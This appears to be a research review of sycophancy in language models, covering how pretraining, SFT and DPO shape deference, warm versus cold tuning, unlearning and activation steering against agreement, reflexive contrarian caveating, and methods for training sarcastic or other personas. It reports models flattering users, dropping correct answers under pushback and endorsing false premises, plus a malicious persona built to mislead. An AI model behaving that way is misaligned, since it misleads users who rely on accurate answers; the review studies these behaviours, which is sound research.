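A user can state a wrong belief before the model answers or object afterward. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that these two situations produce different results. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five model families and used two measures:

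gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 70% and the suggested one 20%, a gap of about 1.25 in natural log probability. A trained model gives them 98% and 0.5%, a gap of about 5.3. If the user's claim pushes both models by 2, the base model's answer changes but the trained model's doesn't.

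Post-training made the models' typical lead for their own answers about 2 to 20 times larger. A trained model may therefore change its answer less often even if the user influences it just as much. The larger lead also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

The base models all deferred to claims in the prompt. They gave more weight, for example, to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the trained models ranked the claims in the same order as their base models in 196 of 200 cases.

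The tendency to give way in conversation mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test largely kept their correct answers. Every trained model abandoned more correct answers than its base model, and this was already true after SFT. DPO then made Tülu 3 give way less and OLMo-2 give way more. When the user's reply named a wrong answer, the trained models adopted it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

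Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, likewise found that base models generally give way much less. The high SycEval scores for base models seem to contradict this, but the tests differ. SycEval's rebuttals include arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reason. SycEval also uses a model judge to grade free-form answers, which base models often write badly.

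### Preference pairs with no sycophancy in them

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training made Olmo 3 much more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. The researchers challenged its answers to 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 32% of the time after preference training with DPO.

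In nearly half of the DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B's answer was automatically labeled as better than the one by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training Olmo 3 on these pairs alone raised its rate to 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels to favor the smaller model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The pairs contained almost no visible sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples in the full DPO dataset had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not reduce the effect.

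The likely explanation is that DPO learns whatever distinguishes the two teacher models. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is:

r(y) = ln( P_preferred(y) / P_rejected(y) )

Here P_preferred and P_rejected are the probabilities that the two teachers assign to answer y. This rewards the larger model's habits in general, including giving way. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. SFT on the preferred answers alone increased the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

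Some of the challenges were orders, such as "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately". Larger models tend to follow instructions better, so Olmo 3 may have partly learned to obey. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from a tendency to agree.

### How far preference training is to blame

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Yang et al., Yao et al. and Blank et al. all found that DPO made Tülu 3 give way less often and models in the Olmo family give way more often. They disagree about the size of the Olmo increase, which in Olmo 3 was about 3 points for Yang et al. and 20 for Blank et al. SycEval's forceful rebuttals had already changed many of the model's answers after SFT, while Blank et al. used easier questions and shorter challenges, which left more room for an increase.

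The label swap is the clearest evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy, because it changed only which answers were labeled as preferred. But a rule chose those labels, so the swap isn't evidence that human raters favor sycophancy. GPT models judged the pairs for Tülu 3 and most of the remaining pairs for Olmo 3. The checkpoints of these two models therefore show how preference training on automatically labeled data affects models, but they can't settle whether human preferences cause sycophancy.

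Small open models become sycophantic mostly before preference training. Base models already defer to claims in a prompt, and SFT adds much of the comforting tone and the readiness to back down. Preference training can then strengthen or weaken these habits, depending on which answers the preference pairs favor. It may contribute more to sycophancy in commercial assistants, as the GPT-4o update suggests, but their developers don't publish the checkpoints needed to measure this. To test the standard account directly, researchers could start with a model whose SFT examples were written by people, then train one copy on the preferences of the people who wrote the prompts and another on those of independent raters.

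## Can a model be trained to be blunt without becoming contrary?

Post-training tends to make models gentler in tone and quicker to give in to users, whichever stage causes this. A developer who wants a candid model could train it to sound blunter or train it directly to agree less. Training for a blunter tone helps only if it also makes the model more truthful, and training against agreement can go too far, leaving a model that objects when users are right.

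### Warm and cold versions of the same models

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured how training models to sound warmer affected their errors. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone, then used SFT to train five models on the result. According to their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate feelings and say "we", while keeping every fact unchanged.

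All five warm models made more errors than the originals on questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The overall average was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer.

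About two-thirds of that 11-point gap appeared even when users suggested nothing, so giving in to the user explains only part of the loss. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the models did about as well as before, so they had not simply forgotten things, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warm language in human writing often appears where people avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns the tone also learns the avoidance. The rewriting instructions may also have contributed, because validating someone's feelings is close to agreeing with them.

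The researchers then trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral, which is roughly what bluntness means here. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and condition. Qwen 32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy, and Llama 70B improved slightly. The training therefore made the models blunter with little or no loss of accuracy, but mostly without making them much more accurate.

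The experiment can't show whether the cold models became contrary. Whenever a user suggested an answer, that answer was wrong, so a model that had started to contradict everyone would have done well on those questions.

Large developers want their models to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, which calls for "empathetic" and "engaging" models, and an Anthropic article that calls for a "warm relationship" with users. They leave open the possibility that a model can be both warm and accurate, and suggest rewarding the two together or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

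### Agreeable characters

A model can also take on a personality from its prompt. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small open models playing 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model filled in a 40-item questionnaire about each character to produce an agreeableness score. It then responded in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. A program searched each response for key phrases and scored it 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

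In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. But in all nine, the average character agreed less than the same model did with no character. Llama 3.1 8B's average agreement score was 0.36 as a plain assistant and 0.05 in character. Since even partial agreement scores 0.5, an average of 0.05 means it disagreed at least about 90% of the time.

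The study shows that an assigned personality changes how often a model agrees, but its measure doesn't distinguish a candid character from a contrary one. The opinions covered ethics, politics and personal choices, where there is often no correct answer, and a character who rejected every one would get a perfect score of 0. The study doesn't measure bluntness either, because the program didn't account for tone.

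### Does plain wording get through?

A model can appear to concede while keeping its answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers without giving a reason. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. Its final answers were more candid than its opening lines, which would have misled a user who read no further.

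*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measured how much such wording matters to readers. It tested seven models on requests for study material based on a false statement, such as a student's request for search terms about Beijing being the capital of Japan. The models objected in 65% of their replies, but they typically called the statement false outright in fewer than half of those objections. In the rest, they used softer phrases, such as calling the claim an oversimplification. Replies averaged 47 lines, and the objection took up two or three of them.

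The researchers then had 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese rate how accurate the false statements were, before and after reading a model's reply. For English and German speakers, only replies with an explicit refutation and no praise reliably moved the ratings in the right direction. English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate 47% of the time after these replies and 29% of the time after an indirect objection. The German figures were 44% and 29%. For Chinese speakers, only replies that affirmed the statement first and then objected indirectly produced a significant correction. If the participants were evenly divided, each version had only about 25 readers per language, so this difference between Chinese speakers and the others may not replicate.

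For English and German speakers, then, a model gets its evidence across more often by stating it plainly, though even a plain refutation failed more than half the time. The study measured what people believed afterward, not whether they liked the reply. ELEPHANT, by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, examined preference data on personal advice and found that the preferred answers were more comforting and less direct. Raters may therefore mark down the wording that is more likely to correct them.

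### Training a model away from its own flattery

Instead of changing the tone, a developer can try to remove the agreement. Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, did this with unlearning, which trains a model to make chosen outputs less probable. Their method has four steps:

1. They take 400 prompts in which users describe themselves and ask a question about politics or language research that has no settled answer.
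2. They add an instruction such as "You are a sycophant" and have the model write an answer.
3. They remove the instruction, which leaves an ordinary prompt paired with a sycophantic answer.
4. They train the model to make that answer less likely. To keep it stable, they also train it, with a small weight, to imitate answers it wrote when told not to be a sycophant.

For each sycophantic answer, the training minimizes this loss:

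loss = −(2/β) · log σ(β · L)

L is a weighted average of −log P over the answer's tokens, so it grows as the answer becomes less probable. β is 2.5 and controls how quickly the training eases off. If every token in the answer has a probability of 50%, the training pushes nearly 50 times as hard as it does once those probabilities have fallen to 10%. Easing off keeps the training from damaging the model's other abilities in order to suppress answers the model has already stopped giving.

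Sycophantic answers often open with a stock phrase such as "You are absolutely right!", and a model can lower the probability of the whole answer just by avoiding that phrase. To discourage this shortcut, Ling and colleagues give the first token a weight of 0.05, the next 14 a weight of 0.1 and all later tokens a weight of 1. In a 100-token answer, the first 15 tokens then carry 1.7% of the total weight instead of 15%.

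The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The first row covers nearly 30,000 opinion questions, about a third of them in philosophy, a subject the training left out. The other rows come from 1,000 trivia questions.

| | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the user's side on opinions | 90.4% | 49.0% | 90.9% | 77.5% |
| Adopts the user's wrong answer | 41.0% | 38.7% | 63.6% | 56.5% |
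| Adopts the user's correct answer | 92.9% | 92.8% | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Correct with no suggestion | 78.5% | 79.2% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

On opinions, agreement with the user fell by 41 percentage points in Llama and 13 in Qwen. A model that guessed without regard to the user's views would match them about 45% of the time. Llama ended up close to that rate, which suggests it was mostly ignoring the user's views rather than routinely opposing them.

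The trivia results are more relevant to candor. Neither model became contrary, since both accepted correct answers as often as before. But Llama adopted wrong answers only 2.3 points less often, and Qwen 7.1 points. Nearly all of Llama's improvement was on questions with no factual answer.

The special weights, the paper's refinement of an existing method, made little difference. Without them, average agreement on opinions was 49.8% for Llama and 79.2% for Qwen, less than two points higher than with them for both models. DPO on pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers did not change Llama's score. But this run made at most 25 updates, at a tenth of the learning rate used for SFT, so it doesn't show that preference training can't reduce sycophancy.

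Ling and colleagues also report that the models became more creative. A judge preferred the unlearned models' stories to the originals' 88% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. The judge was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict which stories get more votes on Reddit. Other measures rose only slightly. A creative writing score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 40.2 to 42.0 for Llama and from 31.1 to 34.2 for Qwen, and scores for naming unrelated words rose by one or two points. A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning stories are, so one small change that consistently affects the judge's choice could be enough to produce 88%.

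Across 30 saved versions of Llama, the less sycophantic ones had higher win rates (correlation −0.96). But both scores changed during training, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. Ling and colleagues say they have not established that reducing sycophancy caused the higher win rates.

### Steering against sycophancy

A developer can also steer a model's activations away from sycophancy while it writes, without retraining it. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, looked for a more precise way to do this in Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model rewrite its answers three times in a row to be more sycophantic, and three times to be less so. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into separate features, and kept those that grew steadily stronger from one rewrite to the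 next. They then zeroed the features that rose with sycophancy while the model answered new prompts.

On 50 test prompts, the steered model and a plain instruction against sycophancy both scored 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is less sycophantic. Persona vectors, an earlier steering method, scored 0.43. With so few prompts, the gap between the two steering methods is only about two standard errors, and the steered model's score was the best of ten settings tried.

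The score averages three parts of ELEPHANT: comforting the user, using indirect language and accepting the user's framing. The first two concern manner, so a model could improve its score considerably just by becoming blunter. A model that also rejected every user's framing would do even better. Like the test of agreeable characters, the score doesn't distinguish candor from contrariness.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested how Llama 3 8B responded when users took opposite sides of the same question. Users said in one conversation that the Earth was flat and in another that it was round. Other pairs of conversations used opposing opinions, such as preferring cats or dogs. Buchan then steered the model using the average difference between its activations when it disagreed and when it agreed.

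Before steering, the model agreed with both sides of some questions, such as cats versus dogs, 93% of the time. Steering cut that agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with correct factual statements by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. A test that used only false statements would have missed the second drop, because the model almost never agreed with them even before steering.

The damage depended on the prompt, and it was worst where the model showed little sycophancy to begin with. In those conversations, the prompt cast the model as a friend having a casual chat. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with both sides only 5% of the time, yet even weaker steering reduced its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

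### When giving way is right

Making a model resist objections has a similar drawback, because the user's doubt is sometimes justified. Qwen3-4B abandoned correct answers under challenge 6.1% of the time, and Lee's steering reduced that to zero. But the model also became stubborn about its mistakes, correcting only 1.5% of its wrong answers, down from 13.8%, and its overall accuracy didn't change.

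Whether a challenge helps or harms depends on three numbers. If a is the share of answers that are correct at first, k the share of those that the model abandons and c the share of wrong answers that it fixes, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · c − a · k

Suppose a fraction a of a model's first answers are correct, and when challenged it fixes a fraction c of its wrong answers and abandons a fraction k of its correct ones. The challenge raises accuracy whenever a is below c / (c + k). When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens before its final answer, it fixed 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its correct ones, which put the break-even point at 76%. Its first answers were 66% correct, so being challenged raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it fixed 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. A benchmark that forces short replies can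 therefore make useful reconsideration look like sycophancy.

Lee steered Qwen3-4B without letting it reason first, so steering might do less harm when the model can write a full reply. Lee also tried to steer only when the model's first answer seemed right. This would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points if Lee had known exactly which answers were right, but using the best estimate available from the model itself raised it by at most 0.4 points. A model can stand firm selectively only if it can estimate accurately whether it is right, and these small models' estimates were not accurate enough.

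Instructions take less effort than steering, but their effects vary. In Bohacek and colleagues' test, one instruction matched steering, but it mainly had to change the model's manner. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the instruction barely affected how often it abandoned correct answers or fixed wrong ones. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that an instruction against sycophancy did not uniformly preserve correct answers across three Chinese models. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, starting a reply with "Wait a minute" made the models object to more false statements, but some models also objected to more true ones.

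### Objecting by reflex

Some users think the newest models have already overcorrected. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* (November 20, 2026), Horn complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic constantly add caveats or dispute small points, whether or not the claim deserves it. Horn's example, from Claude Opus 5.5, is "the literal claim is wrong, but a weaker version of it is plausible". Horn guesses that this habit could be an attempt to avoid sycophancy, a show of sophistication or something that reinforcement learning rewarded, and considers it less harmful than GPT-4o's flattery.

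This is one user's impression. The user quotes a single example and doesn't count how often the objections were justified. The habit is contrary without being blunt, since the model disputes the claim and softens its objection in the same sentence. The test with correct and mistaken claims could measure this habit, as long as the correct claims were true exactly as stated.

Training could teach a model to object by habit if most of the claims it sees are false. Suppose a developer rewards a model for judging users' claims correctly, and 90% of the claims in the training data are false. A model that always objects gets the reward 90% of the time, while a model that correctly judges 85% of true claims and 85% of false ones gets it only 85% of the time. If half the claims are true, the model that always objects gets the reward only 50% of the time, and the model that judges each claim gets it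 more often.

The developer could then train bluntness separately, using pairs of answers that give the same verdict, one in plain words and one in gentle words. The developer would mark the plain answer as preferred when the user has asked for directness, and the gentle one when the user has asked for tact. The experiments above cover parts of this plan. Cold training changed the manner without much loss of accuracy, and unlearning slightly reduced agreement with wrong answers without changing agreement with correct ones. None of the experiments combined the two kinds of training and then tested the result on users who were right.

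## Which methods give a model a chosen personality, and does it last?

A developer who wants a sarcastic assistant can tell a model to be sarcastic, alter its internal activations while it writes, or train it further. All three methods can produce recognizable sarcasm, but they differ in how much they degrade the rest of the answer and how easily the model drops the persona.

### Instructions

ChatGPT users can choose a preset personality under "Base style and tone" in the settings. In September 2026, OpenAI's help page listed Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Cynical is one of the older presets. OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky in November 2025, according to The Independent's *OpenAI launches ‘Quirky’ new personality for ChatGPT*. It retired the Nerdy preset in March 2026 after its training had also affected other answers. Users can also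 adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm on top of the preset, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*. OpenAI added these controls in December 2025, and they were still available in October 2026, when *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) described them.

Cynical is the sarcastic preset. OpenAI's sample reply to a question about photosynthesis includes the remark that plants have figured out how to eat sunlight, "which is frankly showing off".

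A preset works largely through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes part of the Nerdy preset's prompt, which told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". OpenAI had also rewarded the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning, so that preset depended on training as well as instructions.

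The presets change how ChatGPT talks but not what it can do, and they mostly don't affect the work a user requests. A user who has chosen Cynical and asks for a résumé should get an ordinary résumé. This partly meets the second condition for a deliberate trait, that it is absent when nobody wants it. In another sample, a user worries about a message that someone read an hour ago without replying. With the Cynical preset, ChatGPT teases the user about inventing "plot twists" but adds that the silence doesn't reflect on their worth. However, OpenAI chose these samples, and they don't show how often the preset's cynicism is well timed.

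The presets' names only loosely indicate how candid their replies are. The Candid sample reply to a user facing a big presentation ends with "You've got this", although the model has no information about the presentation. For a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour, the Candid reply is that the silence "means nothing about you". The Efficient reply is that "without more data you cannot conclude anything", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

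Instructions can also lose their effect. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, an essay on the release of GPT-5.1, the OpenAI executive Simo acknowledged that user-defined personalities had sometimes drifted during a conversation. Simo promised that the new model would follow such instructions more reliably across turns, but gave no measurements. A saved memory or a later request can also override a preset. This is often useful, because a user who has just had bad news can ask the model to drop the Cynical preset.

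### Steering vectors

While it processes text, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises them through a series of layers. Steering changes these numbers directly. Chen, Arditi and colleagues set out a widely used recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, applied it to 36 stylistic preferences, including being "blatantly sarcastic". For sarcasm, the steps are:

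1. A strong model writes instructions that call for sarcasm, instructions that forbid it, and ordinary questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee.
2. The model that the researchers want to steer answers the questions under both sets of instructions.
3. A model judge scores the answers for sarcasm from 0 to 100. The researchers keep the sarcastic answers that score above 50 and the plain ones that score below 50.
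4. They average the activations at one layer over each group of answers and subtract one average from the other.
5. When the model answers new questions, without any instruction to be sarcastic, a program adds a multiple of that difference to its activations at every token.

In symbols:

v = average(h, sarcastic answers) − average(h, plain answers)

h_new = h + α · v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. Suppose two of the activations average 3 and 1 in the sarcastic answers, and 1 and 2 in the plain ones. For those two, v is (2, −1), and steering with α = 1.5 adds 3 to the first and subtracts 1.5 from the second. Both groups of answers discuss coffee, so subtracting one average from the other largely cancels out the topic and leaves the difference in manner.

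Steering strength is hard to choose. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors. As they raised the strength, the target trait peaked at a low or moderate setting and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. They also compared steering with giving the same model a plain instruction. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

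| Kind of behavior | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's general disposition but can't supply knowledge. A Marie Curie vector changes the tone of an answer without adding facts about Curie's life. Sarcasm looks more like a disposition than a biography, so it should be one of the easier traits to steer toward. That is uncertain, though, because the paper reports that stock characters reached higher peaks than personality traits in its tuning runs.

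Steering also reduced coherence and relevance more than instructions did. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 88 for prompted models. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, apparently including some at steering strengths nobody would choose in practice.

Subbiah and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning the layer and strength for each preference and requiring an average coherence of at least 75. Some vectors still had little effect or produced incoherent text in the two models they tested, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters. In both models, formal tone, informal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten most successful preferences, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten least successful. Sarcasm was in neither group.

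Their explanation is that steering works best for qualities that run through a whole answer, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. If so, steering should suit a sarcastic tone better than a joke, because a punchline depends on a few words in the right place, and steering adds the same vector to both the set-up and the punchline.

Subbiah and colleagues tuned the vectors on short general questions. When they used the same vectors for emails and summaries, many of the preferences came through much more weakly, especially in summaries. A sarcasm vector that works on questions about coffee may therefore need retuning for emails.

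Combining vectors weakened them further. Applying two at once lowered the average strength of the traits by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. With four, most methods produced answers that on average showed none of the requested preferences or went against them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found this kind of interference only between traits that both needed steering. Traits that a model already showed by default remained stable.

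Some of these weaknesses come from the simple method of steering with a plain difference of averages. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared several steering methods on the traits from *Persona Vectors*. At a coherence score of 80, the difference of averages reached a trait score of 49.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, while the best newer method reached 99.1. In Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were closer, at 74.8 and 87.2.

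### Merging personas for creative work

Subbiah and colleagues found that combined vectors dilute each other, but this may not matter if the aim is originality rather than a particular style. In *BILLY*, Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the vectors of several personas, such as a creative professional and an environmentalist, and used the average to steer small models. The tasks included finding unusual uses for a mug and scientific uses for a spoon.

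The table gives GPT-4o-mini's originality scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four kinds of task, and 11 volunteers' scores for a small sample of answers.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Prompt that assigns several roles | 3.4 | not rated |
| Discussion among several models | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Merged persona vectors | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The merged vectors were also faster than a discussion, taking 19 seconds per question instead of 513. Going from one persona to three improved originality, but adding more brought no clear gain.

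One published example leaves it unclear what improved. Asked to redesign a hospital, the model proposed community gardens when steered with the environmentalist vector. When the creative professional vector was added, it proposed "Fractal Forests", ephemeral gardens inside glass domes. Pai and colleagues regard the second proposal as a fusion of two perspectives. It could also be much the same idea in fancier language, and a judge that rewards unusual wording would score it higher either way.

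### Training the persona into the model

Training removes the need for a prompt or a vector. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small chat models to adopt each of 11 personas: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They made the sarcastic assistant in three stages.

The researchers first wrote constitutions, each a list of about ten statements in which the assistant describes its own character. The sarcastic persona is a witty assistant that jokes, "pokes holes in nonsense" and deflects bad questions. They revised the constitutions after testing early versions of the models.

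DPO then trained the small model on pairs of answers to the same prompts. The preferred answer came from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which was given the constitution and answered in character. The rejected answer was the small model's usual one. The pairs did not include the constitution, so the small model had to learn to be sarcastic without being told to. A small extra loss term trained it to imitate the preferred answers, which helps keep them from becoming less probable along with the rejected ones.

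In the last stage, the model produced its own training data. It answered ten prompts about itself, including a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In one conversation, two sarcastic copies analyzed the process of watching paint dry in great detail. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts was meant to teach the model finer details of the character that the constitution had left out.

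The researchers asked Llama at each stage of training what it most liked to talk about with humans. The original model gave a numbered list of eight topics. After DPO, it joked about people who still find their cat cute when it wakes them at 4 a.m. After the final stage, it mocked the question and the idea that code running on a server has favorite things.

Maiya and colleagues then had a model judge pick the more coherent of two in-character answers. The table shows how often the judge picked the fully trained model's answer, averaged over all 11 personas.

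| Trained model against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the preferred answers for DPO, so it may have favored models that had learned its style. Unlike the standard recipe, the steering method changed most layers at once, and the researchers had to set its strength by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma.

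One pair of sarcastic answers shows the difference in coherence. When a user suggested that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the steered Llama lapsed into capital letters and a very long chain of hyphenated words. The trained Llama mocked the user's "internet research" and pointed out that medical professionals generally get paid whether or not people vaccinate. Its reply was candid as well as sarcastic because it explained what was wrong with the claim.

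### Persistence and control

To test whether the personas last, Maiya and colleagues added one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts, such as to ignore any role-play and answer in a way "that feels true to your real identity". They then used a classifier, a small model trained to recognize the 11 personas, to check whether each answer was still in character. Models given the persona through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering worked well at keeping Llama and Gemma in character but poorly for Qwen. The trained models stayed in character most reliably on average, and those that completed the final training stage did better than those trained with DPO alone.

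In a second test, the original model gave an ordinary answer to a question, the user replied "tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well the classifier could identify the persona. This score accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications and has a maximum of 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
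| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and the model's own reflections | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

So the trained persona withstands a single instruction or one out-of-character reply, but neither test covered long conversations or later training on other tasks.

A trait can last without being deliberate. Four of the eight instructions explicitly asked for a neutral tone, no particular style or the manner of a standard assistant, as a user might reasonably do before discussing a funeral. The prompted model did what the user asked when it dropped its sarcasm. A model that stays sarcastic scores well on this test but fails the second condition for a deliberate trait.

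A better test would separate attempts to trick the model out of its persona from sincere requests for a different tone. An ideal sarcastic assistant would stay sarcastic in ordinary replies and long conversations but stop when a user asked it to. Maiya and colleagues report only the average over all eight instructions, so we can't tell whether any model made this distinction.

The constitution for the humorous persona has a related problem. It commits the assistant to finding thoughtful ways to introduce levity "even when discussing serious or complex topics". It also says that teasing should remain respectful, but the assistant is still meant to joke almost everywhere. A model that learned this constitution perfectly would tell most of the wanted jokes and many unwanted ones, like one of the assistants in the counting test.

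### Effects on general ability

Maiya and colleagues report that their training had little or no effect on general ability, except in a malicious persona whose constitution called for misleading answers. They ran five standard benchmarks only on that persona and two others, Loving, which is gentle and supportive, and Flourishing, which they describe as a candid assistant that tells hard truths. They did not run them on the sarcastic or humorous models.

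Most score changes with the Loving and Flourishing personas were small, but Qwen's scores changed considerably on two tests. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with Flourishing and to 47.4% with Loving, with standard errors of just over one point. Llama's score fell by 3 points with Flourishing, while Gemma's rose slightly. A constitution that calls for hard truths therefore didn't make the models reliably better at recognizing truths. But Qwen also gained more than 10 points on a commonsense reasoning test with both personas, so the training didn't only make it worse.

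Training also made the three models' personalities more alike. The researchers repeatedly gave each model two traits from a list of about 150, had it choose which to display, and ranked the traits by how often it chose them. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the Loving persona. So training models on the same constitution can replace the usual assistant manner with a different one that they all share.

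### A sarcastic tone and a good joke

All of these methods change a model's manner more readily than its skill. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused in one sentence. The sarcastic version also refused, but first suggested that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. Maiya and colleagues had set out to change the model's voice without changing its decision.

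A tone is largely a set of habits a model can repeat in any answer, such as mock praise, rhetorical questions and weary asides. But a good joke has to fit its own set-up, so the model must find a new joke each time. Lange's headline models repeated a joke about Trump's hair, which showed that they had learned only a habit. A classifier that looks for sarcasm would give a stale sarcastic remark the top score.

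Character training may change a model's ideas as well as its tone, but the evidence is one example. When the researchers asked Llama for a haiku, the original model wrote about snow and moonlight, and repeated requests produced very similar poems. The humorous version still wrote about snow after DPO, but after the final training stage it compared its thoughts to popcorn. The new poem is less predictable, though the humorous model might write about popcorn every time.

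None of these studies had people rate whether the sarcastic or humorous models were funny. A fair test would have people rate jokes from the original and trained models on the same subjects. It would also include sarcastic remarks with no real joke, to check that raters weren't just rewarding the tone. HumorGen came closer to training a model to be funny, because it chose examples by how funny a judge found the jokes rather than how well they matched a character.

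### Preference training as the tool

Open Character Training is largely preference training, since it relies on DPO. Even before the final stage, the personas were recognizable in most replies. This is good evidence that preference training doesn't have to produce a bland assistant.

However, the researchers labeled every in-character answer as preferred because of how they had produced it, so the pairs reflected no human preferences. DPO could also have taught the small model other differences between its answers and GLM 4.5 Air's, just as Olmo 3 learned to give way to users from pairs written by two Qwen models. Training another copy on answers GLM wrote without the constitution would show how much of the change came from the persona. Training a copy only to imitate the in-character answers would show whether DPO was needed.

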